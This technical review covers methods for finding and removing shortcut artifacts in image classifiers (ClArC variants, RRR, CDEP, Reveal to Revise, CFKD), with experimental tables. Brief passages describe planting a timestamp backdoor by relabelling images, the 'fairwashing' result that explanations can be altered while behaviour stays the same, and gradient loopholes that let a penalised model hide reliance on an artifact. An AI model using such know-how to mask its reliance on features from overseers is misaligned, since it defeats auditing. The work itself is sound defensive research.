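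The two-unit network from the P-ClArC example computes the score $x_1 + x_2$ and predicts A if the score is positive. The first unit responds to the object, and a watermark raises the second from 0 to 3. With the correct direction, (0, 1), A-ClArC changes a clean B image from (−1, 0) to (−1, 3). The score is then 2 and the network wrongly predicts A, so training lowers the weight of the second unit. With the tilted direction, (0.6, 0.8), the same image becomes (1.16, 2.88). The first unit's value now resembles that of an A image, but the label is still B, so training also reduces the network's reliance on the object.

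Successful retraining can lower accuracy on an ordinary test set, because the artifact helps the network classify those images. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the correction worked or that it damaged the network. To tell these apart, Anders and colleagues compared each corrected network with a control that had the same amount of further training on unaltered images. They tested both networks on the original images and on images with the artifact added.

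In the coloured-digit experiment, the researchers coloured 20% of the digits in every class and continued training. All the networks then scored about 99% on the ordinary test set and almost as well when every test digit was coloured. This was an easy case because the researchers knew exactly what the artifact was and could add it to the pixels.

### A-ClArC on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16 for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on 100 classes. They first pasted the artifacts into the pixels of 20% or 50% of the training images. Accuracy on the original validation images did not visibly fall compared with the controls. With the artifact in every validation image, the results varied:

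| Artifact | A-ClArC compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Chinese characters on cartons | Clearly better |
| Jigsaw pattern | Much better, reaching about 50% accuracy |
| Mannequin head | Slightly better |
| Watermark on garbage trucks | At best very slightly better |
| Small Latin-letter watermark on cartons | No visible improvement |
| Rounded corners on stoles | No visible improvement |

The last three artifacts had hardly affected the uncorrected network, so there was little for A-ClArC to improve. The two clear successes may overstate how much of the shortcut A-ClArC removed. The characters and the jigsaw pattern both cover part of the object, and the corrected networks had trained on images covered in the same way. They may have learned to recognise partly hidden objects as well as to stop associating the pattern with its class. A second control, trained and tested with a pattern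 that belongs to no class, would separate the two effects.

Anders and colleagues also compared heatmaps before and after training. A-ClArC steadily reduced the relevance of the garbage truck watermark, even though accuracy barely changed. Further training of the control increased the relevance of the Chinese-character watermark.

They then repeated the experiment with CAVs at the input, an intermediate layer and a deep layer. The artifacts were the jigsaw pattern, the grey border on mountain bike pictures, the coloured pattern on ocarinas and the mannequin head. They altered each training image with a probability of 50%, mixing its original activations and the CAV in equal parts. On unaltered images, the corrected networks did as well as the controls. When the researchers added the CAV to every validation image, the corrected networks did far better than the controls, and at the best layer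 they almost matched their own accuracy on unaltered images. The best layer was the input for the jigsaw pattern and the deep layer for the mannequin head.

These gains look larger than the gains from pasting, but the test added the same CAV that the networks had trained with, so it could not show whether that CAV was wrong. The ocarina network did very well on this test, even though retraining had failed to remove the relevance of the whole coloured pattern.

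The example heatmaps for the other three artifacts were better. In a jigsaw picture of a panda, the outlines of the pieces lost relevance and the panda's head gained some. In the mountain bike picture, relevance moved from the border to the bike and rider. The mannequin's head lost more relevance than in the control, while the stole lost less. Each comparison uses only one picture.

### Penalties that need pixel masks

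Another approach leaves the images unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's explanation gives weight to the artifact. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty on input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Someone first marks the irrelevant pixels of each image in a mask *A*, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if pixel *d* of image *n* should not matter and 0 otherwise. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

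$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network assigns the correct label a high probability. In the second, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class *k*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge those of relevant ones. If the network already assigns its answer a high probability, a small change even to a relevant pixel should make little difference, and nobody knows in advance how large that pixel's gradient should be.

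They tested the penalty on *Decoy MNIST*, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. Adding the penalty, with masks marking the squares, raised test accuracy to about 96%, which is what the same kind of network reached on ordinary digits.

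A developer may not have to mask every image. In an experiment with tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify, masking about 5% of the images was enough to make the network switch rules. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 masks (0.2% of the images) were enough.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version without masks. They trained a network, then trained another with a penalty on gradients at the pixels where the first network's had been largest, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the second network ignored the squares well enough to recover normal accuracy, but some later networks used them again. The method produces a series of models that rely on different features, and a person still has to judge which is sound.

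Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with *contextual decomposition*, which splits the network's score into the contribution β of a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), penalises the difference between β and a target, which is zero for an artifact. CDEP computes β during the forward pass, so it takes less time and memory than a gradient penalty, which needs the gradient of a gradient.

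They tested CDEP on the ISIC patches. Software produced the masks by dividing each photograph into regions and picking out those whose colour was unlike skin. The AUC on test images without patches was 0.89 with CDEP, 0.87 with ordinary training, 0.88 with deletion and 0.75 with Right for the Right Reasons. For that last method, though, memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

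*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) gives reason to doubt that gradient penalties are so much worse. On Decoy MNIST, test accuracy was 78.9% with ordinary training, 97.1% with CDEP and 98.8% with Right for the Right Reasons. On the ISIC images, the three were within two percentage points of one another, both with and without patches. The small differences on ISIC are weak evidence of whether the penalties removed the shortcut, because a network that treats the patches as a sign of a benign lesion classifies the patched images correctly.

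Both methods need masks, which are slow to draw by hand. Masks also work poorly for an artifact such as brightness or a colour cast, which covers the whole image. The mask would include the object, so the penalty would discourage the network from using the object as well as the artifact.

### Penalising sensitivity to a CAV

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which replaces the mask with a CAV, so the developer only needs to know which images contain the artifact. If $a(x)$ are the activations at the chosen layer and *f* computes the score from them, the loss is

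$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV uses, and squaring it penalises positive and negative values equally. As in A-ClArC, the developer freezes the layers up to the CAV and trains the rest.

For the linear score $x_1 + x_2$, the weights are (1, 1) and the gradient is the same for every image. With the correct CAV, (0, 1), the sensitivity is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the penalty is 1 before multiplying by λ. Reducing the second weight to 0 removes both the penalty and the shortcut.

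With the wrong CAV, (0.6, 0.8), weights of (0.8, −0.6) also give a penalty of zero, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But these weights still use the watermark, now as evidence *against* class A:

| Image | Activations | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A, watermark | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | −1.0 |
| B, clean | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
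| B, watermark | (−1, 3) | 2 | −1 | −2.6 |

In the last column, the watermarked A image scores lower than the clean B image, so no threshold can separate the classes. P-ClArC fails in the same way with this CAV because it reduces the weights to (0.16, −0.12), which have the same proportions. In RR-ClArC, the classification loss penalizes such a solution, so the result depends on λ.

With several classes, RR-ClArC combines the class scores $f_i$ using weights $m_i$:

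$$\Big(\nabla_a \Big[\sum_i m_i f_i(a(x))\Big] \cdot v\Big)^2$$

Setting every $m_i$ to 1 can hide a shortcut. If the artifact raises one class score by 1 and lowers another by 1, the effects cancel and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore choose each $m_i$ at random as 1 or −1 for every image. In this example, the penalty is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. In general, the average equals the sum of the squared sensitivities of all the classes, so opposite effects no longer cancel on average. In their experiments, random signs did slightly better than equal weights.

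To correct a single class, the developer sets its weight to 1 and the others to 0. This is useful when the artifact resembles a proper feature of another class. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to pictures of tench, a fish, and then identified the ImageNet classes, such as "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "menu", whose scores rose most when a timestamp was present. In VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered accuracy on these classes. RR-ClArC did not lower it when penalising only the "tench" score, but caused a similar drop when penalising all the classes.

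### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose settings such as λ by comparing accuracy on a validation set. Ross and colleagues warn that this can fail if the validation images contain the same artifact in the same classes, because the shortcut then improves validation accuracy. They recommend increasing λ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. In their experiments, a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced the network to guessing.

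Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values of λ, the strength of the penalty in RR-ClArC, between 50 and 10¹² and chose among them on validation sets. The best value ranged from 10⁴ to 5 × 10¹¹ depending on the network and dataset, so a value that works for one model is a poor guide for another. As λ increased, accuracy on images with the artifact rose to a peak and then fell. Relevance on the artifact was lowest near this peak. When λ was much higher, some of the heatmaps no longer made sense. To find the peak, a developer needs validation images in which the artifact does not predict the class, such as images from every class with the artifact pasted in.

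### How well RR-ClArC worked

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on four datasets. They inserted the artifact into three of them. In the fourth, CelebA, the artifact was shirt collars, which were already in the images.

| Dataset | Task | Artifact | Affected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | Estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray | Extra brightness | 20% of one age group |
| ISIC 2019 | Classify skin lesions | Message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values | 8–12.5% of melanomas |
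| ImageNet | Recognise 1,000 kinds of object | Timestamp | 50% of tench pictures |
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair | Shirt collar | Collars are rare with blond hair |

The ImageNet artifact, a timestamp, was partly a backdoor. The researchers also added it to 0.1% of images from all classes and relabeled those images "tench" to make the networks more sensitive to it.

All the networks trained for ten more epochs, including the uncorrected ones and those later corrected with P-ClArC. The ClArC methods used pattern CAVs from the last convolutional layer. The table compares them with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR). Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact. For CelebA, the second number comes from real photographs of people with collars.

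| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
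| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
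| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in 11 of the 12 cases and tied with P-ClArC in the other. It raised this accuracy by 10 to 28 percentage points. A-ClArC also raised it in every case, by 2 to 19 points, but P-ClArC sometimes lowered it sharply.

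RR-ClArC's advantage is clearest for brightness and the hidden message, where no useful pixel mask exists. For collars, it beat RRR by only 0.6 to 2 points, within the margin of error. On ImageNet, its lead over A-ClArC was also small, 0.7 to 1.7 points. The researchers tuned λ separately for each dataset and network but report no similar search for A-ClArC, so part of that lead may come from tuning.

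RR-ClArC did not significantly reduce accuracy on clean ImageNet images, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC, by 4.6 points for the same network on CelebA and by 4 points for ResNet-18 on Bone Age. Dreyer and colleagues write that the method did not significantly hurt clean accuracy, though they expect some loss when the CAV overlaps with useful features. Part of the shortcut can also remain. For VGG-16 on ISIC, the hidden message still lowered the corrected network's accuracy by 17 points.

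RR-ClArC increased the training time of VGG-16 by about 20% on average, compared with 73% for RRR. For EfficientNet-B0, RRR took 4 to 13 times as long as ordinary training, while RR-ClArC took at most about 1.5 times as long. A-ClArC added almost no training time.

### Can a model change its explanations but not its behaviour?

A penalty on explanations is useful only if it also changes how the model behaves. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved that for any classifier there is another that behaves identically on the data but has almost arbitrarily different explanations. The ClArC paper cites this result as a reason to doubt that penalties on explanations reliably correct a model.

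Something similar can happen without any attempt to deceive. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) points out that a gradient describes only small changes around one image. A model can have a gradient of zero for an irrelevant feature at every training image and still respond to larger changes in that feature, unless the model is very smooth. For example, the score $x_1 + x_2$ could become

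$$x_1 + x_2^2 - \tfrac{2}{9}x_2^3$$

The watermark changes $x_2$ from 0 to 3, and the new score equals the old one at both values. The new score's slope along the second unit, $2x_2 - \tfrac{2}{3}x_2^2$, is zero at both values. The RR-ClArC penalty would therefore be zero for all four images in the earlier table, even with the correct CAV, but the watermark would still add 3 to the score.

A-ClArC does not have this loophole, because its loss depends on the network's predictions when the artifact is present. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* recommends training on altered inputs for this reason, but finds that this becomes less effective when there are many irrelevant features.

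RR-ClArC did better than A-ClArC on images with the artifact in all 12 comparisons, so the loophole was probably not a major problem there. One likely reason is that the correction was applied at the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 is followed by little more than averaging and a single linear layer. If the rest of the network is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so a sensitivity of zero means that a step of any size along the CAV has no effect. This protection is weaker in VGG-16, which has several nonlinear layers after that point.

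The objection does rule out using heatmaps as proof of a correction. Dreyer and colleagues measured the share of relevance on the timestamp in VGG-16, and it was a poor guide to accuracy:

| Correction | Relevance on the timestamp | Accuracy with the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 43.5% |
| RRR | 6.8% | 49.6% |
| P-ClArC | 15.9% | 62.6% |
| A-ClArC | 12.2% | 60.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 8.7% | 62.6% |

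RRR reduced the relevance most but improved accuracy least. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) found a similar mismatch. Training with expert masks helped networks on data that differed from the training data, but the networks whose heatmaps moved closest to the masks did not reliably improve the most.

Low sensitivity to the CAV does not prove that the network ignores the artifact either, because RR-ClArC directly trains the network to reduce that sensitivity. In EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity from 1.47 to 0.00 (in the researchers' units), but the share of relevance on the collar fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. The network may still have used aspects of the collar that the CAV did not represent. The TCAV score is also limited because it counts only the direction of each effect, not its size. In ResNet-18 on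 ISIC, the sensitivity fell from 8.19 to 0.11, but the score was still 0.76, well above the neutral value of 0.5.

Measuring accuracy on images with the artifact added to the pixels tests whether the correction changed the model's predictions or only its explanations. After RR-ClArC, VGG-16's accuracy on timestamped images rose from 43.5% to 62.6%, which could not have happened if only the explanations had changed. If an artifact only strengthens correct answers, the developer can instead remove it and check that the score falls less than it did before the correction.

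These tests cover only the kind of artifact that the developer adds or removes. A network that ignores one style of timestamp might still respond to another. Collars are harder to paste convincingly, so Dreyer and colleagues used real photographs of people wearing them. The higher accuracy on those photographs is good evidence that the networks' behaviour changed, but people with collars also differ from people without them in hairstyle and sex, so the correction may also have affected how the networks use those features.

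## Tests of the whole procedure, from detection to correction

In most of the ClArC experiments, the researchers already knew which images contained the artifact. An analyst who starts with SpRAy has only a cluster, and any mistakes in it carry over into the CAV, the correction and the choice of the final model.

### Reveal to Revise

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, joined the steps into a cycle:

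1. **Find a suspect.** Look for outlying clusters with SpRAy, or use CRP to view the images in which each channel had the most relevance.
2. **Label and locate it.** Collect the images with the artifact, fit a CAV to them, and propagate the CAV's score back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap becomes a mask of the artifact, so nobody has to draw one by hand.
3. **Correct the model.** Use the CAV for P-ClArC or A-ClArC, or the masks for Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) or CDEP.
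4. **Test it again.** Cut the artifact out of some images, paste it into the test images, and measure accuracy and the relevance on the artifact. Then return to the first step.

The researchers tested the cycle on the ISIC 2019 skin images and on 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, using VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They also planted an artifact, the words "Clever Hans" at a random size, position and angle, in 10% of the melanoma images and half of the X-rays of the youngest children.

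In the X-rays, the networks used the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand to show which side it is. The dataset's creators had scaled all the hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's size. CRP revealed this shortcut, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it, possibly because the marker is common within each age group and so does not set some of the group's images apart from the rest.

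In the correction step, the researchers trained only the last dense layers, for ten epochs. The table gives accuracy on skin images with the artifact pasted in. They did not apply CDEP to EfficientNet-B0.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | RRR | CDEP | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, bandage | 71.5% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-18, bandage | 76.8% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 76.2% |
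| EfficientNet-B0, bandage | 80.1% | 80.1% | – | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16, planted text | 19.1% | 32.4% | 18.9% | 19.1% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-18, planted text | 35.6% | 75.7% | 59.4% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, planted text | 30.2% | 65.9% | – | 29.8% | 79.4% |

Pahde and colleagues write that all the methods generally improved the models. They name the planted text in VGG-16 as the only exception, but P-ClArC did not help with the planted text in any of the three networks. RRR was the most consistent method. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than five points in every case.

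The gains for real bandages were at most three points. There was little to gain, because the uncorrected networks had lost only five to nine points to the bandages, and some of that loss came from bandages covering part of the lesion.

The test for natural artifacts has a weakness, because the same procedure produced the masks for the correction and cut out the artifacts for the test. If it missed the end of a ruler, the correction would ignore that part and the test would not contain it.

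The researchers then went through the cycle three times with VGG-16, using RRR against skin markers, bandages and rulers in turn. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn a shortcut. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.4% on images with skin markers, from 71.5% to 74.5% with bandages and from 68.7% to 71.8% with rulers. On clean images it barely changed (80.1% before and 79.9% after). The corrections therefore did not undo one another, although each gain was modest.

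After the correction, SpRAy also no longer grouped the bandage images into a distinct cluster. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, since RRR directly trains the network to change its explanations. No new shortcuts appeared, but the researchers warn that they might if more of the network were retrained.

### Four kinds of medical data

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extends the cycle with a way to improve incomplete labels. Each image gets a score $s = v^\top a(x)$, its activations measured along the CAV. A person checks the highest-scoring images that have no artifact label, corrects the labels and refits the CAV, repeating these steps until the labels stop changing. For bandages and rulers, the ranking had an AUC of at least 0.97 in every network and layer tested. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the AUC in VGG-16 ranged from 0.70 at an early layer to 0.98 at a deeper one. Some of the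 top-ranked images contained artifacts that earlier labelling had missed.

The researchers planted an artifact in one class of each of three image collections. The table gives accuracy before any correction, first on clean images and then on images with the artifact. ViT-B-16 is a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

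| Data | Planted artifact | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | Black circle, as from a microscope, on 20% of melanomas | 85% / 25% | 87% / 28% | 81% / 27% |
| Images of the digestive tract (HyperKvasir) | Timestamp on 10% of diseased cases | 97% / 68% | 97% / 60% | 93% / 42% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts | 83% / 52% | 81% / 42% | 80% / 25% |

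The fourth collection, PTB-XL, contains electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers added a constant signal to half of the recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle, in the first second of one of the twelve channels. When they added it to every test recording, overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but the false positive rate for that diagnosis rose from 0% to 43%.

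No single search method exposed every artifact. Images with rulers clustered together in a hidden layer's relevance maps but were scattered in the pixel maps. The altered electrocardiograms also formed a cluster, but it did not stand out as an outlier because it made up half of the class. PCX, which models typical predictions as well as unusual ones, assigned these recordings to a prototype of their own. The researchers knew what they had planted, so the results are stronger evidence that a suitable method exists for each artifact than that an analyst without that knowledge would have picked it.

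For ResNet-50, reactive ClArC raised accuracy on images with the artifact to 60% for skin lesions, 92% for the digestive tract and 76% for chest X-rays, without reducing accuracy on clean images. RR-ClArC raised it further, almost to the accuracy on clean images. P-ClArC was again the least reliable. In VGG-16, it reduced the relevance on the black circle more than any other method, but accuracy on images with the circle remained poor. On the chest X-rays, it greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

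The main results for RRR used exact masks of the planted artifacts, not masks from the detection step, so they show how well RRR works when detection is perfect.

### Transformers

The vision transformer learned the planted shortcuts at least as strongly as the other networks, but its shortcuts were harder to study. In its last layer, a unit's activation can be positive or negative, so a large activation does not mean that a concept is strongly present. SpRAy clearly separated the brightened X-rays, but inspecting individual units did not reveal the brightness. For images of the digestive tract, the prototypes showed valid clinical features and no artifact. Ranking by CAV also found pacemakers less reliably, with an AUC of 0.86.

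The researchers considered backward-pass explanations unreliable for vision transformers, so they used SHAP instead of LRP to locate artifacts. SHAP estimates the contribution of whole image regions. The corrections only partly removed the shortcuts. RRR improved accuracy the most, and RR-ClArC reduced sensitivity to the CAV the most.

There is less evidence for language models. In their DistilBERT experiment, Linhardt and colleagues tested a correction for a planted sentence but did not search for an unknown shortcut. DistilBERT is also far smaller than most current language models.

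### A harder test with few images

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on scarce data with a very strong accidental correlation. They ran each correction that needs artifact labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

| Dataset | What the network should detect | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
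| Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, the researchers made two versions, each with 1,000 images. In the *symmetric* version, the artifact occurs in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, as in the watermark example. In the *asymmetric* version, it occurs in half of one class and 2% of the other, so only one group is small. Follicles has about 1,500 images, and the researchers left its natural correlation unchanged. This gave nine datasets.

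They trained one ResNet-18 on each, starting from random weights. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but its average group accuracy on the test set was 55.3%.

### Labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tried many settings for SpRAy and usually drew the clusters by hand. They got usable labels for five of the nine datasets. The table gives the share of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there.

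| Dataset | Large groups | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% and 99.8% | 100% and 81.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2%, 98.4% and 99.8% | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 99.1% and 99.4% | 20.0% and 58.3% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3%, 64.5% and 99.8% | 81.8% |

The labels for background brightness were nearly perfect. For gender, the researchers could not get usable labels from either version. On symmetric Camelyon17, they got labels for only one of the two classes.

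The watermark was surprisingly difficult for SpRAy, whose original success was finding a source tag in horse photographs. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there, and it missed four others. The tag in the horse photographs was either present or absent, whereas every image here had a watermark, ranging from invisible to solid. The researchers counted a watermark as bold if it was more than half opaque, so some images lay close to the boundary. The ten unsmiling faces with bold watermarks may also have been too few to form a consistent pattern.

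Clusters also formed around features other than the intended artifact. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of them. In the symmetric version, all of these images happened to show healthy tissue, so the bar predicted healthy tissue. They stood out more than the small group with the unusual colour cast, and SpRAy separated them instead. In the Blond dataset, the images clustered by background colour, which suggests that background and hair colour were correlated in the small sample.

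These cases are evidence against using SpRAy to label a chosen artifact, but SpRAy may have found unknown artifacts in them. A network could well have used the black bar, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or the backgrounds and did not test whether the networks relied on them.

An analyst would probably get worse labels than the usable ones here, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and could compare their clusters with the true labels. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would find the same clusters. Such a person also couldn't tell that the labels for Squares were excellent and those for Smiling were poor.

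### The five corrections

P-ClArC removes the CAV from the activations, and RR-ClArC trains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it. Delzer and Bender also trained the layers after the P-ClArC projection, whereas Anders and colleagues proposed P-ClArC as a correction that needs no training. This may explain why P-ClArC did less damage in Delzer and Bender's study than in others.

The next two methods come from research on robustness and do not use explanations. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) trains the network to do well on its worst group instead of on average. If $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average loss in group *g* and $n_g$ is the number of images in that group, the aim is

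$$\min_\theta \max_g \left(\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and *C* is a constant. The second term gives small groups extra priority, since good results on a few training images are less likely to carry over to new ones. In the symmetric datasets, the training groups have 392 or 8 images, so this term is seven times as large for the small groups. In practice, the method trains on all groups at once and increases the weight of those with high losses. It also needs a strong penalty on large network weights, or the network will simply memorise the eight images.

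*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned to detect the proper features and merely gives the artifact too much weight in its final decision.

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) creates new training images. For each existing image, a generative model makes a *counterfactual*, a slightly altered version that changes the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class changed as well. For example, the generative model might turn a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man, and the network might change its answer to "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the new image joins the training data with the label "blond". This adds images of blond men, the group that was too small. If the hair did change colour, CFKD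 discards the image. CFKD needs no artifact labels, but it needs a teacher who can classify the images correctly.

### Results with the true labels

The table gives average group accuracy on the test sets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
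| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
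| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

Averaged over the nine datasets, CFKD gained 19 percentage points, RR-ClArC 14, P-ClArC 11, Group DRO 7 and DFR 4. CFKD had the best score on six datasets and was the only method that helped much on Blond, where gender involves many features and a single CAV probably cannot represent it.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, the order was almost reversed. RR-ClArC lowered average group accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1% and CFKD left it unchanged, while the other three methods gained about six points. CFKD's failure looks more serious than RR-ClArC's when judged by worst-group accuracy, which CFKD lowered from 42.1% to 36.2% and RR-ClArC raised to 54.9%. Group DRO had by far the highest worst-group accuracy, at 75.6%.

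The researchers examined CFKD's altered tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong. The images looked plausible to them, but judging cell structure takes expertise in pathology. A developer who cannot tell whether the altered images are good counterfactuals has little evidence about why CFKD failed.

Average accuracy can also rise a lot while accuracy for one group stays low. On symmetric Smiling, CFKD raised average group accuracy to 79.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 51.2%. P-ClArC's was 27.6%.

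### How label errors affect the correction

The next table compares average group accuracy with true labels and with SpRAy labels for the five datasets where SpRAy gave usable labels. CFKD does not use the labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% |
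| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% |

Using SpRAy labels lowered accuracy by about one point on average for Group DRO and three to four for the others, which is less than one might expect from such poor labels. P-ClArC still improved on the uncorrected network in all five cases, by 11 points on average. But on Camelyon17 it gained only one point, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 32.2%. RR-ClArC lowered the Follicles network's accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

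One way label errors can harm a correction is by distorting the CAV. Of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy labelled as having bold watermarks, 24 had faint ones. If those 24 were otherwise typical, the difference between the two groups' average activations would shrink to about a fifth of its true size, while the random variation would fall by less than half. The CAV would then contain roughly three times as much noise relative to the artifact.

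Label errors also interfere with choosing the final model. If most validation images in the "unsmiling, bold watermark" group really have faint watermarks, a network that still uses the shortcut will classify them correctly and appear to have stopped using it.

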